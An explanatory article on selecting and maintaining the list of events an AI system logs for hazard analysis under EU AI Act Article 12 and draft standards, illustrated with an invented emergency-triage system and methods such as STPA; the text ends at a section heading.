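# Choosing which events an AI system should log for hazard analysis, and keeping the list current

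## What is a logged event, and what does hazard analysis need from it?

Event logging is the automatic recording of what happens in and around software while it runs. An AI system's log can hold the data it received, the output it returned, any errors, and what users did next. Recording all of this takes storage, slows the system and accumulates personal data, so developers decide in advance which events to keep. They write these down in an event list, with a reason for each. If the system could injure people or infringe their rights, the event list becomes part of the safety work, because it determines which dangers will show up in the log.

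Developers look for those dangers through hazard analysis, the systematic search for potential sources of harm and the sequences of events through which they could cause it. Engineers in fields such as defence and health care already rely on it. The European Union's AI Act links logging to risk in law, since Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the rules apply to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act.

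Most of the vocabulary comes from two draft standards. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated the first, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), in May 2026. Public comment on it closed on 20 August 2026, according to the committee record cited in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). The second, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging. Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, though neither text was finished then. The definitions of "log" and "log entry" below follow the 2025 draft and could still change.

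### Events, logs and log entries

prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state of any type, or a change in a particular set of circumstances, over time. Its examples include a change in a temperature reading, a connected device switching off, predictions becoming less accurate, and a drop in a measure of data quality. An event need not be harmful or unusual. It can have several causes and consequences. It can also form part of a causal chain, which makes the concept useful for hazard analysis, since hazard analysis studies such chains.

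A note to the definition adds that an expected change that does not occur is also an event. The idea comes from general risk management. Under ISO Guide 73 (2009), in the extract on the Czech site nlfnorm.cz, an event can "consist of something not happening". ISO 31000 (2018), whose definition is reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Event*, narrows this to something expected that does not happen. The narrower wording is more practical because an unlimited number of things are not happening at any moment, and only an expectation identifies the few whose absence matters.

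The note makes logging harder for developers because, unlike most changes, an absence produces no signal that software can catch. To record an absence, someone has to write down beforehand what should happen and by when, and the software has to check whether it did. Without that check, a gap in the log could mean that nothing was due, that something was due and nobody did it, or that the recording had stopped.

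The log is the stored record of events, and its basic unit in ISO/IEC 24970 is the log entry. An entry can contain a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and an indication of severity. The international draft lists "user override" as one possible event type. It also allows entries that people write by hand, and logs that include records that are not strictly events, such as periodic snapshots of memory use.

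An event is separate from its log entry. Most events in and around a system never produce an entry because nobody has set a trigger for them. A trigger is a condition that produces a log entry when it is met.

### Harm, hazard, hazardous situation and risk

Much of the safety vocabulary in the AI drafts comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on how to deal with safety in all kinds of products. CEN's draft on managing the risks of AI systems, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026), adopts the guide's terms with some changes. The logging draft takes its definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous situation from prEN 18228, but has no definition of risk of its own.

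| Term | Meaning in the AI drafts | Relation to Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights | Adapted: adds fundamental rights, drops damage to property or the environment as a harm in itself |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Same definition, new notes |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards | Same definition |
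| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Same definition, shorter note |
| Event | A change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur | Not from the guide; close to ISO 31000 |
| Log, log entry | The stored record of events, and its basic unit | Not from the guide; from ISO/IEC 24970 |

The change to "harm" affects logging the most. Damage to property or the environment now counts only when it can result in injury or in interference with rights. Interference requires no loss. *AI Risk Management* gives the example of covert surveillance, which can interfere with a person's privacy even if that person never finds out. Someone whose rights a system has quietly infringed may not complain or appear in a hospital's records, as an injured patient might, so the log could be the only evidence.

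The two European drafts differ slightly on when threats count as hazards. prEN 18229-1 treats threats to an AI system, and the system's vulnerabilities, as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. In *AI Risk Management*, cyber threats can be hazards and can also cause them. A team deciding whether to include attempted intrusions on its event list would benefit from choosing which draft to follow. Under either draft, an attack can start a sequence that ends in harm, so it is worth considering for the list.

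### An example: ranking emergency patients

In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI system reads a patient's vital signs and a nurse's typed notes, then proposes a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse confirms or changes it. Hospitals already use similar software. TechTarget describes KATE AI, which uses the intake form and the patient's health record to give nurses a severity score.

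The hazard is a priority that is too low for the patient's condition. It causes no harm by itself, and the nurse may spot the mistake and move the patient up. The hazardous situation arises if the nurse accepts the priority and a seriously ill patient waits unobserved in the waiting room. The harm is deterioration that earlier treatment would have prevented.

The software in this example cannot record the hazard directly. If it had the information to identify a priority as too low when proposing it, it would have proposed a different one. But it can log events that make the mistake more likely or reveal it afterwards, such as a blood pressure reading that never arrived, a nurse's correction, or a second set of measurements much worse than the first. Choosing which events to log consists almost entirely of finding such signs.

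### What the log contributes to hazard analysis

Some of these signs come early enough to act on. Suppose the hospital's rule is that staff measure a waiting patient's vital signs again after a set time. If the time passes without new measurements, an expected change has failed to occur, and the patient may be waiting unobserved. A log entry that reaches a nurse within minutes can still prevent harm. Other warnings build up slowly. When nurses raise the proposed priority for one group of patients week after week, each correction is what ISO Guide 73 calls a near miss, an event without consequences, and together they suggest that the system underrates that group. ISO/IEC 24970 likewise distinguishes uses that need logs in real time from uses that can wait for later analysis. Both kinds of warning work only if a person or other software reads the entries.

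When a patient has deteriorated, the hospital needs to work out how it happened. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), investigators of a serious incident must be able to reconstruct what happened, identify the state the system was in, and back their findings with records that others can examine. In the triage case, they need records of the software's version, the readings and notes it had received, the priority it proposed, the priority the nurse chose, and the time of each.

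What the hospital should fix can depend on the order of those entries. Suppose the notes mention chest pain and the system proposed a 4. If the nurse typed those words after the proposal appeared, the fault lies in how the desk works, or in a screen that shows proposals too soon. If the words were already there, the model had the information and gave it too little weight. Without a timestamp for the notes, an investigator would have to rely on a busy nurse's memory to tell these two cases apart.

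The term for this ability is traceability. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the AI Act uses the word once and never defines it. According to a note in prEN 18229-1, traceability means that the logs give a sufficient account of how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it still matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose (the use its provider specified). Hazard analysis needs more than this, because the triage system could run exactly as released, on the patients it was meant for, and still rank one of them too low. Logs that are sufficient to prove conformity may therefore lack the detail needed to explain an accident.

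Logs also let a team check the assumptions it made before release. Guide 51 breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a "hazardous event" (an event that can cause harm), and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The developers of the triage system have to estimate all three in advance. They might assume that few seriously ill patients will walk in without an ambulance crew, that the software will rarely underrate how ill they are, and that nurses will catch most of its errors. Once the system is in use, the log can replace some of these estimates with counts.

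The usefulness of these counts depends on which events the system logs. If it records only corrections, the team learns how many there were but not out of how many proposals, so the log must also cover ordinary cases. A confirmation does not prove that the priority was right, because a tired nurse may have agreed with a mistake. To detect such mistakes, the hospital must compare the log with what later happened to the patient, and the triage software may not have access to that information.

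### The event log and the hazard log

Safety engineers also keep a "hazard log", which is easily confused with a log of events. In *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence follows a British defence standard in defining it as a continually updated record of a system's hazards, the accidents they could cause and the steps that lead from one to the other. It covers what "could conceivably happen" as well as what already has. According to the ministry's guidance, some people find the name misleading because the log also contains the measures against each hazard, the risk evaluation and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks suppliers of health software for a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring.

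The system produces the event log as it runs. For the triage system, this log is empty at launch and grows with every patient. The safety team writes the hazard log, which exists months before launch. It might have a single item for "proposed priority too low", listing the ways this could lead to harm and the safeguards against it, including the nurse's confirmation and the repeated measurements.

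The event list connects the two documents, as long as each event on it refers to a hazard. An entry for a missed measurement is then evidence about a safeguard that the hazard log describes as in place. If such entries are common, the team judged the risk by assuming a safeguard that was often absent. A run of odd entries that matches nothing in the hazard log may be harmless, or it may be the first sign of a danger that the analysis missed.

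### Writing the list before the system is in use

All of this depends on having the right events on the list, but developers have to write the list before they have seen the system running. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 says that developers and other stakeholders "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". What is important to log can also change later, as users' needs and operating conditions shift or as other AI systems begin to interact with this one. ISO/IEC 24970 leaves open whether an AI system could adjust its own logging in response or whether people must reconfigure it. A note in prEN 18229-1 similarly says that a provider has not necessarily identified a system's risks before release.

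Logging everything reduces performance and uses more storage, as the international draft acknowledges, and in a hospital it also raises privacy concerns for patients and staff. Leaving an event out causes a problem that shows only later, because a developer can add a trigger for it at any time, but the trigger will record nothing from before it was added.

Imagine that some months after the launch, nurses on the night shift start asking for a proposal before typing their notes. The system now ranks their patients on vital signs alone. No one expected this, so the list has no event for a proposal made without notes. When the hospital notices that patients are deteriorating in the waiting room at night, the team can start logging when notes are missing, but it cannot tell which earlier proposals the software made without them.

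## What must the event list cover under the EU AI Act and its draft standards?

Article 12 of the AI Act, which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. It names three purposes, and the system must be able to record the events relevant to each. The Act has no list of these events that the developers of the triage system could copy. The provider has to work out which events are relevant, and much of the draft standards concerns how to do so.

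### The three purposes in Article 12

One purpose of logging is to identify situations that may lead to the system "presenting a risk" or to a substantial modification. Article 12 takes the legal term "presenting a risk" from Article 79(1), and CEN's logging draft, prEN 18229-1, takes its definition from a 2019 EU regulation covering products in general. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if it could adversely affect health, safety or other protected public interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The draft narrows this to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

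A triage system therefore "presents a risk" in the legal sense only when the danger exceeds an acceptable level, although every such system carries some risk in the engineering sense because it will sometimes rank a patient too low. A single correction by a nurse rarely shows that the danger has exceeded that level, but a rising share of corrections might. The provider has to set much of the threshold itself, since *AI Risk Management* requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels.

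A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An update that the provider assessed in advance does not count. A change probably does count if the hospital connects the triage system to a new type of monitor whose readings are so different that the system no longer meets its accuracy requirement. The log can help establish who made the change. This matters because a deployer that substantially modifies a system can take on the provider's obligations, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* explains.

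The second purpose is post-market monitoring. According to the same paper, Article 72 requires data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and, in some cases, a study of how it interacts with other AI systems. If nurses in the example start dictating their notes to an AI transcription tool, the triage provider would need to know which notes came from that tool, because a transcription error could lower a patient's priority.

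The third purpose, under Article 26(5), is to let deployers monitor the system's operation. The provider designs the logging, but the deployer, in this case the hospital, relies on it. A monthly accuracy figure may be enough for the provider's analysts but useless to the nurse in charge of tonight's waiting room, who needs to know that a patient's repeat measurements are overdue. Both groups can use the same event, though they may need it at different speeds and in different forms.

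### The minimum for remote biometric identification

Article 12 sets a fixed minimum for only one kind of system: remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Face recognition on a street camera is an example. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
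- the reference database against which the system checked the input data
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

This minimum helps an investigator examine a false match, since it preserves the input and the names of those who checked the match. It helps much less with missed matches, because the article does not require the system to keep the input when it fails to recognise someone who is in the database. The omission may be deliberate, since keeping the face of every passer-by would create a serious privacy problem. But it means that even a complete set of the required entries covers only one of the two ways such a system can be wrong.

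The Act sets no minimum log content for the triage system. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* makes the same point about credit scoring, noting that remote biometric identification is the only high-risk use in Annex III for which the Act prescribes log content.

### When the logging duty begins

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms 2 December 2027 as the date for the uses listed in Annex III. It sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the medical devices regulation, so the date for a triage system depends on whether it is high-risk under Annex I or Annex III.

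Systems already on the market are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so it also covers later copies of an unchanged design. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage system in 2029 that is exempt from Article 12's logging requirement, provided the same design was on sale before the deadline. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, even if their design has not changed.

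Other duties that depend on good records have already begun. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that since 2 August 2026 providers have had to investigate the serious incidents they report, and people affected by certain decisions have had a right to an explanation from the deployer. For about sixteen months, a provider may have to find the cause of an accident even though Article 12 did not require it to log the events that led to the accident. Providers therefore have a practical reason to write the event list before the law requires one.

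### How prEN 18229-1 sorts events

prEN 18229-1 repeats the purposes of Article 12 almost word for word and then sorts the events to log under five headings. The table below matches them to Article 12. The examples from the triage system are invented and do not come from the draft.

| Purpose in Article 12 | Heading in prEN 18229-1, in short | Possible event in the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk | 5.5.2: events for analysing hazardous situations that could bear on whether a system presents a risk | A patient with a low priority has much worse vital signs at the second measurement |
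| The same | 5.5.3: other events for analysing hazardous situations that could either endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or bear on whether a system presents a risk | The system proposes a priority without a blood pressure reading |
| Identifying situations that may lead to a substantial modification | 5.5.4: events indicating potential substantial modifications | Readings start to arrive from a type of monitor that the provider has not assessed |
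| Post-market monitoring | 5.5.5: events for post-market monitoring | A nurse confirms or changes a proposed priority |
| Monitoring by the deployer | 5.5.6: events for supporting the deployer in monitoring system operation | Repeat measurements become overdue |

Article 12 never mentions hazards, but the draft's headings tie two of its five groups to the analysis of hazardous situations. The heading of 5.5.3 is also wider than the legal threshold, since it covers hazardous situations that can present risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not the system as a whole "presents a risk". A team working from Article 12 alone could argue that a missing blood pressure reading is too minor to log, but that argument is harder to make under the draft's wording.

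A contents list for the German edition of CEN's draft includes a table headed "Summary of events to log", so the draft does not leave the choice of events entirely to the provider. According to its introduction, the draft also contains "requirements for how to determine exactly which events are logged", and a separate clause covers continual reassessment of the choice. An earlier version also set requirements for risk management activities to identify the appropriate events, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, the German electrotechnical association.

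The draft's examples of events cover changes in inputs, performance, computing resources, security and data, but not user actions. The formal definition of an event is broad enough to include a nurse overriding a priority, but a team that used the examples as a checklist could log the machine in detail and record almost nothing about the people working with it.

### How the hazardous situation changes the requirements

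prEN 18229-1 does not require the same logging of every system. The provider first determines how much traceability suits the intended purpose. It then compares the hazardous situations it has identified with a table of "traceability levels", Table 1, which pairs characteristics of a hazardous situation with additional requirements.

Under the first row, if any identified hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed. The AI Act itself sets a lower minimum for logs. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, providers and deployers must keep logs under their control for at least six months, while the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

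How long logs are kept could determine whether anyone can explain an injury. Suppose a patient with an unrecognised stroke waits two hours because the system proposed a 4 and the nurse accepted it. The patient survives with permanent weakness in one arm, but nobody connects the weakness with the wait until a specialist reviews the case eleven months later. If logs were kept for six months, the hospital would have a general description of how the system works but no record of what it did that evening. Under the first row of Table 1, the provider would have had to consider this delay between injury and review when setting the retention period.

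The requirement also gives the team a reason to choose events carefully and leave out details that would not help to attribute harm, because entries that may have to be kept for years cost more to store and expose patients' data for longer. The word "identified" limits the requirement. If the hazard analysis never considered strokes with mild early symptoms, or any other route to irreversible harm, the row would not extend the retention period.

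### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems worldwide, so it is not built around the AI Act. This paragraph describes the 2025 draft, and the final text may differ. CEN's edition of that draft requires logging functions to record events relevant to identifying situations in which the system could present a risk "according to the risk management process" and to monitoring the system in proportion to its risks. The draft does not list substantial modification among these purposes, so a provider that followed only the international draft could miss a group of events that Article 12 requires the system to be able to record.

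The draft contributes to the event list mainly by splitting the choice of events into three decisions. The provider must consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it should log.

In the triage example, the team might first decide that the software should detect a missing blood pressure reading before it proposes a priority, which means building a check for it. The team then considers when a missing reading is relevant. It may matter little for a patient ranked 1, whom staff will treat at once, but it could hide the early signs of shock in a patient ranked 4. Finally, the team decides what to log, which might be every relevant case or only those where the reading is still missing after the nurse confirms the priority.

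Some mistakes in these decisions are easier to correct than others. If the software already detects missing readings but discards them as irrelevant, the team can change a rule and start logging them the same day. But if nobody built a check for missing readings, the team has to develop, test and release one first.

Logging is also only one way to manage a risk. Under the draft, providers are to select the events to log on the basis of risk, "including determining the most effective and efficient way to manage the risk". The triage team could make the software refuse to propose a priority without a blood pressure reading. The team would then not need to log proposals made without one, but it would have a new event to consider, because busy staff might type in a made-up value to get past a refusal.

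Risk also affects how often the system logs. The system needs to log inputs and outputs that matter for detecting events at a frequency that is technically feasible and lets the provider manage the risk. The draft's example is logging more often during a cyberattack. The same reasoning could apply when a waiting room is so crowded that nurses have less time to catch mistakes.

### What the provider must write down

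Under the 2025 draft, the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and the criteria for logging them. It must also recommend how often and how broadly to monitor and log relevant events. If memory, processing power or privacy limits the logging, the provider must justify those limits. The documentation must also specify how the system handles failures, such as the log's memory filling up. All of these duties apply "as applicable", which leaves some room for judgement.

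These duties let reviewers challenge an event list. A statement such as "We log every correction of two or more levels, because we judged smaller ones to have little effect on waiting times" contains a claim that a reviewer can test against the hospital's data, whereas "We log nurse corrections" leaves little to examine.

The draft requires documented reasons for two of the three decisions, relevance and logging, but no item in its documentation list mentions the third, which events to detect. A reviewer could read detailed reasons for every event on the event list without learning that the team had considered and rejected a check for overdue measurements. A provider can close this gap by also recording which events it decided not to detect and why.

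prEN 18229-1 has its own clauses on technical documentation and on instructions for use. The latter are important for the triage system because the provider writes the event list, but the hospital needs to know what the log contains before it can monitor anything with it.

### How the drafts depend on one another

The European logging draft names ISO/IEC 24970, prEN 18228 on risk management and a standard on quality management as normative references, so some or all of their content counts as part of the draft's own requirements. According to Leon Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation and the European draft connects it to the AI Act.

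The draft standards for logging (prEN 18229-1) and risk management (prEN 18228) depend on each other. prEN 18229-1 shares its hazard terms with prEN 18228, and providers can use its Table 1 only after they have identified hazardous situations. prEN 18228 has prEN 18229-1 as its only normative reference, but cites it under a longer title that also covers transparency and human oversight. This suggests that the reference predates a change in the logging draft's scope. ISO/IEC 24970 has no normative references, but it mentions prEN 18228 as one example of a risk management standard that providers can apply.

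| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage | Planned publication by CEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Enquiry (comments from national standards bodies) began on 28 May 2026 and has closed | 30 May 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | Final draft by June 2026 | 14 June 2027 for the European edition |
| prEN 18228 | AI risk management | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 |

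The international text may have advanced further. The German standards institute DIN refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, a form normally used for a published standard, but still labels CEN's European edition a final draft. Portail Qualité in Luxembourg lists the quality management standard as published and the two other European drafts as still under development.

Following these standards will create a presumption of conformity only after they are published and then referenced in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, submits it for reference. The planned dates leave about six months between the publication of prEN 18229-1 and the start of the Annex III rules for this review and for providers to adapt.

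The first edition may also have known faults. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC (2025), announced an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for the logging draft, an objection raised in summer 2026 might not change the text that providers have to work with in 2027.

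### Do the law and the standard each leave the detail to the other?

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* argues that the rules are circular. Article 12 gives the purposes of logging but not the contents of the logs, so a provider would expect to find the contents in a harmonised standard. But the Commission's formal request for that standard (M/613) contains only two sentences on record-keeping, and they refer back to the Act by calling for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

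The objection is convincing as a reading of the binding texts, because neither requires the triage provider to log a missing reading or a nurse's correction. The paper makes no claim about the contents of prEN 18229-1, and acknowledges that the draft could narrow the objection by supplying what the request left out.

The draft repeats the purposes of Article 12, but it also sorts events into groups, summarises the events to log and makes retention depend on whether harm is irreversible. ISO/IEC 24970 adds the three decisions and the duty to justify criteria. None of these additions comes from the two sentences in the request. The drafts avoid circularity largely by relying on the provider's own analysis of risks and hazardous situations, which is outside both the law and the request.

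*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that a general standard cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, and that logging adequate for a shop's chatbot would not satisfy a forensic audit in law enforcement. It proposes general standards for methods and evidence, supplemented by sector-specific profiles. A profile for emergency care could, for example, name overdue measurements as an event that every triage system must detect.

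Bisconti and Galisai still think that standards can define what a log entry contains, including inputs, outputs, the model's version, the data sources it used and actions it took through other software. Investigators would need these details to explain an accident involving most systems, whatever the sector. Hazard analysis is needed mainly to choose the remaining events, such as the decision that a second set of measurements matters more than the first.

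Part of the objection still holds even if the drafts become final unchanged. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* argues that all three purposes in Article 12 concern the system as a whole, so a provider could satisfy them and still be unable to say which component determined a decision. The definition of traceability in prEN 18229-1 also concerns the system as a whole, so it has the same limit. ISO/IEC 24970 goes further by requiring traceability between events and log entries, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible.

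The provider's judgement about risk therefore determines much of what the log contains. Authorities will be able to demand access to the logs, but for most high-risk systems the law does not specify what the logs should contain. If the triage provider never considers that nurses might request a proposal before typing their notes, it will not compare that hazardous situation with Table 1. Its documentation could then justify every event on the list without indicating that one is missing.

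## How are relevant events derived from a hazard analysis?

Neither the AI Act nor the drafts contain a complete event list, so the triage provider has to derive most of its list from its own hazard analysis. The team starts from the harm, works out which events could lead to it, and looks for points in that sequence where software or a person could notice something.

### From a harm to observable events

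The team begins by describing the harm, the hazard and the hazardous situation as precisely as it can. "A patient with internal bleeding has priority 4, and nobody has checked on her for an hour" is more useful than "The system makes a mistake", because the priority and the missed check both leave traces the team can look for.

*AI Risk Management* has a clause on identifying hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations, and an annex with examples that connect them to harms. An earlier clause covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which under the draft can be unintentional. The team therefore has to consider how hurried nurses will actually use the system, as well as the use described in the instructions.

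Next, the team writes out a sequence of events that ends in the harm. One such sequence for the invented triage system is:

1. A nurse takes the patient's vital signs and types notes.
2. The readings and notes reach the software.
3. The software proposes a 4 for a patient who needs a 2.
4. The nurse accepts the 4.
5. The patient sits down in the waiting room.
6. The time for repeat measurements passes, and nobody takes them.
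7. The patient gets worse.

The team then marks what a person or system could observe at each step. At step 3, the software cannot detect its own mistake, but it can record what it received and what it proposed. At step 6, a clock and a rule are enough to detect the event. At step 7, the only witness may be a relative in the next chair, so the software will have no record unless a member of staff enters the information.

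These observations belong on the list only if they would warn of the hazardous situation, help explain it afterwards, or disprove an assumption on which the system's safety depends. A successful nightly backup does none of these, so it stays off the list, although the hospital's IT department may log it for other reasons. This test settles which events are relevant, which is one of the three decisions in ISO/IEC 24970. The team still has to decide which of the relevant events to log.

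*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, describes a similar process. The provider defines the system's purpose and planned changes, identifies situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification, and then decides what to log for each one. The guide recommends first asking the developers whether existing logs record the events that lead to the risk. If not, the team defines new events and weighs the burden of logging them against the benefit.

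Choosing events separately for each risk keeps the reasons clear, but it can lead a team to undervalue an event that serves several purposes. The time at which a nurse typed the notes might seem too minor to log for any one risk, yet be worth logging for five of them together. A team can avoid this by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of logging each event again once it has the whole list.

### Finding the sequences with STPA

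A team that writes sequences from memory tends to describe the accidents it already has in mind. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the team relies less on memory because it works through a fixed set of questions.

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people, software and equipment in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, which is possible even if nothing breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems. In the triage example, a seriously ill patient could wait too long even if the blood pressure cuff is accurate, the software runs as released and the nurse follows the hospital's procedure. Many older methods instead trace an accident to a part that failed. According to *A powerful new approach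 to loss prevention* (2026), most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

In STPA, a "loss" is any outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, so it can include more than harm. A "hazard" is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. This is closer to what the European drafts call a "hazardous situation". A provider that uses STPA results to apply prEN 18229-1 needs to translate between the two sets of terms.

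The analysis has four steps. The team first defines the losses and hazards and turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "a seriously ill patient must not wait unobserved". It then draws the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what controls each part of the process and what information each controller gets back. In the invented triage example, the team draws three control actions: the software proposes a priority, the nurse sets the final priority, and staff repeat the vital signs of waiting patients.

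In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) explains that a control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies these four ways to the nurse's decision.

| How control can be unsafe | Example in the invented triage system | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The nurse does not raise a priority that is too low | The second set of measurements is much worse than the first |
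| Someone takes an unsafe action | The nurse lowers a priority that was right | The nurse's change, followed by worse measurements |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse sets the priority before the blood pressure reading arrives | A reading with a later timestamp than the nurse's decision |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The priority stays in force although the patient has become more ill | Overdue repeat measurements |

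The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe control action might occur. A common reason is that a controller, whether a person or a program, has a wrong picture of the process. Leveson gives the example of the Texas City refinery, where the operators thought the liquid in a unit was below the required threshold and the tank had no sensor above its maximum fill level. The nurse in the triage example might accept a 4 because she believes the software has taken the blood pressure into account, when the reading never arrived.

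This last step produces many of the events on a list, because one unsafe action can have several causes that each leave different evidence. If nurses accept low priorities because readings are missing, the team needs to log missing readings. If they accept them because the software is usually right and the queue is long, logging missing readings won't help, and the team would do better to compare how often nurses correct the software at busy and quiet times.

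If the team adds a safeguard to address a cause, it has to repeat the analysis with the safeguard included. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software with machine-learning components, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the triage system, a check that blocks implausible priorities would need its own event, since it might block a correct priority for the rare patient who really is that ill.

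### Choosing warning signs

STPA identifies how control could fail, but its standard steps do not include choosing the signs that would reveal a failure. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues developed an extension that does, called EWaSAP (Early Warning Sign Analysis based on the STPA). *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis* (2014), published by Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, describes the three steps that EWaSAP adds to STPA.

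After defining the hazards, the analysts decide who outside the system needs to know if one occurs. Once they have identified the unsafe control actions, they look for outsiders who could notice that a safety constraint has failed. Finally, for each flaw, they specify what to monitor, what kind of sensor could detect it, which data pattern would indicate the flaw, and whom to warn. A "sensor" can be a person. In the triage example, ward staff could report receiving a patient whose condition is much worse than expected from the assigned priority, which would give the provider information that the triage software cannot collect.

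Dokas and colleagues tried the method on the chlorination process at a water treatment works in Cork that serves 120,000 people. They found 43 warning signs, six of which were already in the works' safety management system. Of the other 37, the manager and staff considered 14 important enough to add. Many of the signs were absences, such as a blank display, missing acidity data or an alarm that stayed silent when the pressure was low. Some signs became serious only in combination. A blank display called for a warning, whereas a zero reading together with no flow, no visible disturbance at the injection point and an unexpected test result called for an alert to senior staff.

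The number 37 should be interpreted with care, because the staff confirmed all 43 signs as valid on the grounds that they already used them tacitly in their daily work. The method therefore turned unwritten knowledge into a written list, which is useful when experienced staff leave or when software has to do the monitoring. The case does not show that EWaSAP can find signs that experienced staff would have missed, or that the listed signs come before real accidents.

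Warning signs that people have to report can also disappear from the log. In the same project, staff and officials spent six months testing a system for reporting warnings at another water works, and they used it less over time. If the triage team includes reports from ward staff in its log, it should not assume that fewer reports mean that patients are safer.

### Assumptions as a source of events

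Leveson proposes a more direct way to find warning signs. Every design depends on assumptions, so the team writes them down and monitors whether they still hold. In this approach, a leading indicator is a sign that an assumption has failed or is weakening.

One example of these assumptions comes from TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Its designers required it to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. They assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on this figure, so a rise in traffic would be a reason to redo them even if TCAS had never malfunctioned.

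Other assumptions concerned people. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the ground controller. Safety depended on two controllers being on duty, pilots following TCAS when instructions conflicted, and airlines training them to do so. For some time, the control centre had not kept two controllers on duty at night, and one airline's training had long fallen short of expectations. A log of TCAS alone would have contained neither fact. Similarly, the triage team may need the hospital's staff roster to find out whether anyone was free to repeat the measurements.

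A design can have hundreds of assumptions, so the team has to decide which ones to define events for. Leveson advises against leaving out assumptions that seem unlikely to fail, because estimates of likelihood are often wrong. Boeing assumed that a type of battery failure on its 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Leveson recommends asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and prioritizing by the severity of the resulting hazard.

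This makes it harder to drop an inconvenient hazard, but it also lets in many candidate events. Leveson says that a list should contain no unnecessary checks. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month for the shuttle programme, none of which helped to predict the accident. In practice, an event belongs on the list if it can be traced to an assumption and a response.

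For each indicator, Leveson would have the team record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. For the triage system, the assumption might be that staff repeat the vital signs of waiting patients on time. The software could check every minute for overdue measurements and alert a nurse when it finds one. If this happens often, the hospital could review its staffing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other physical AI systems, has a similar list but adds a deadline for the response and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. Both additions would help in a waiting room, where staff may not respond to an alert if no particular person is responsible for it.

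### Safety performance indicators

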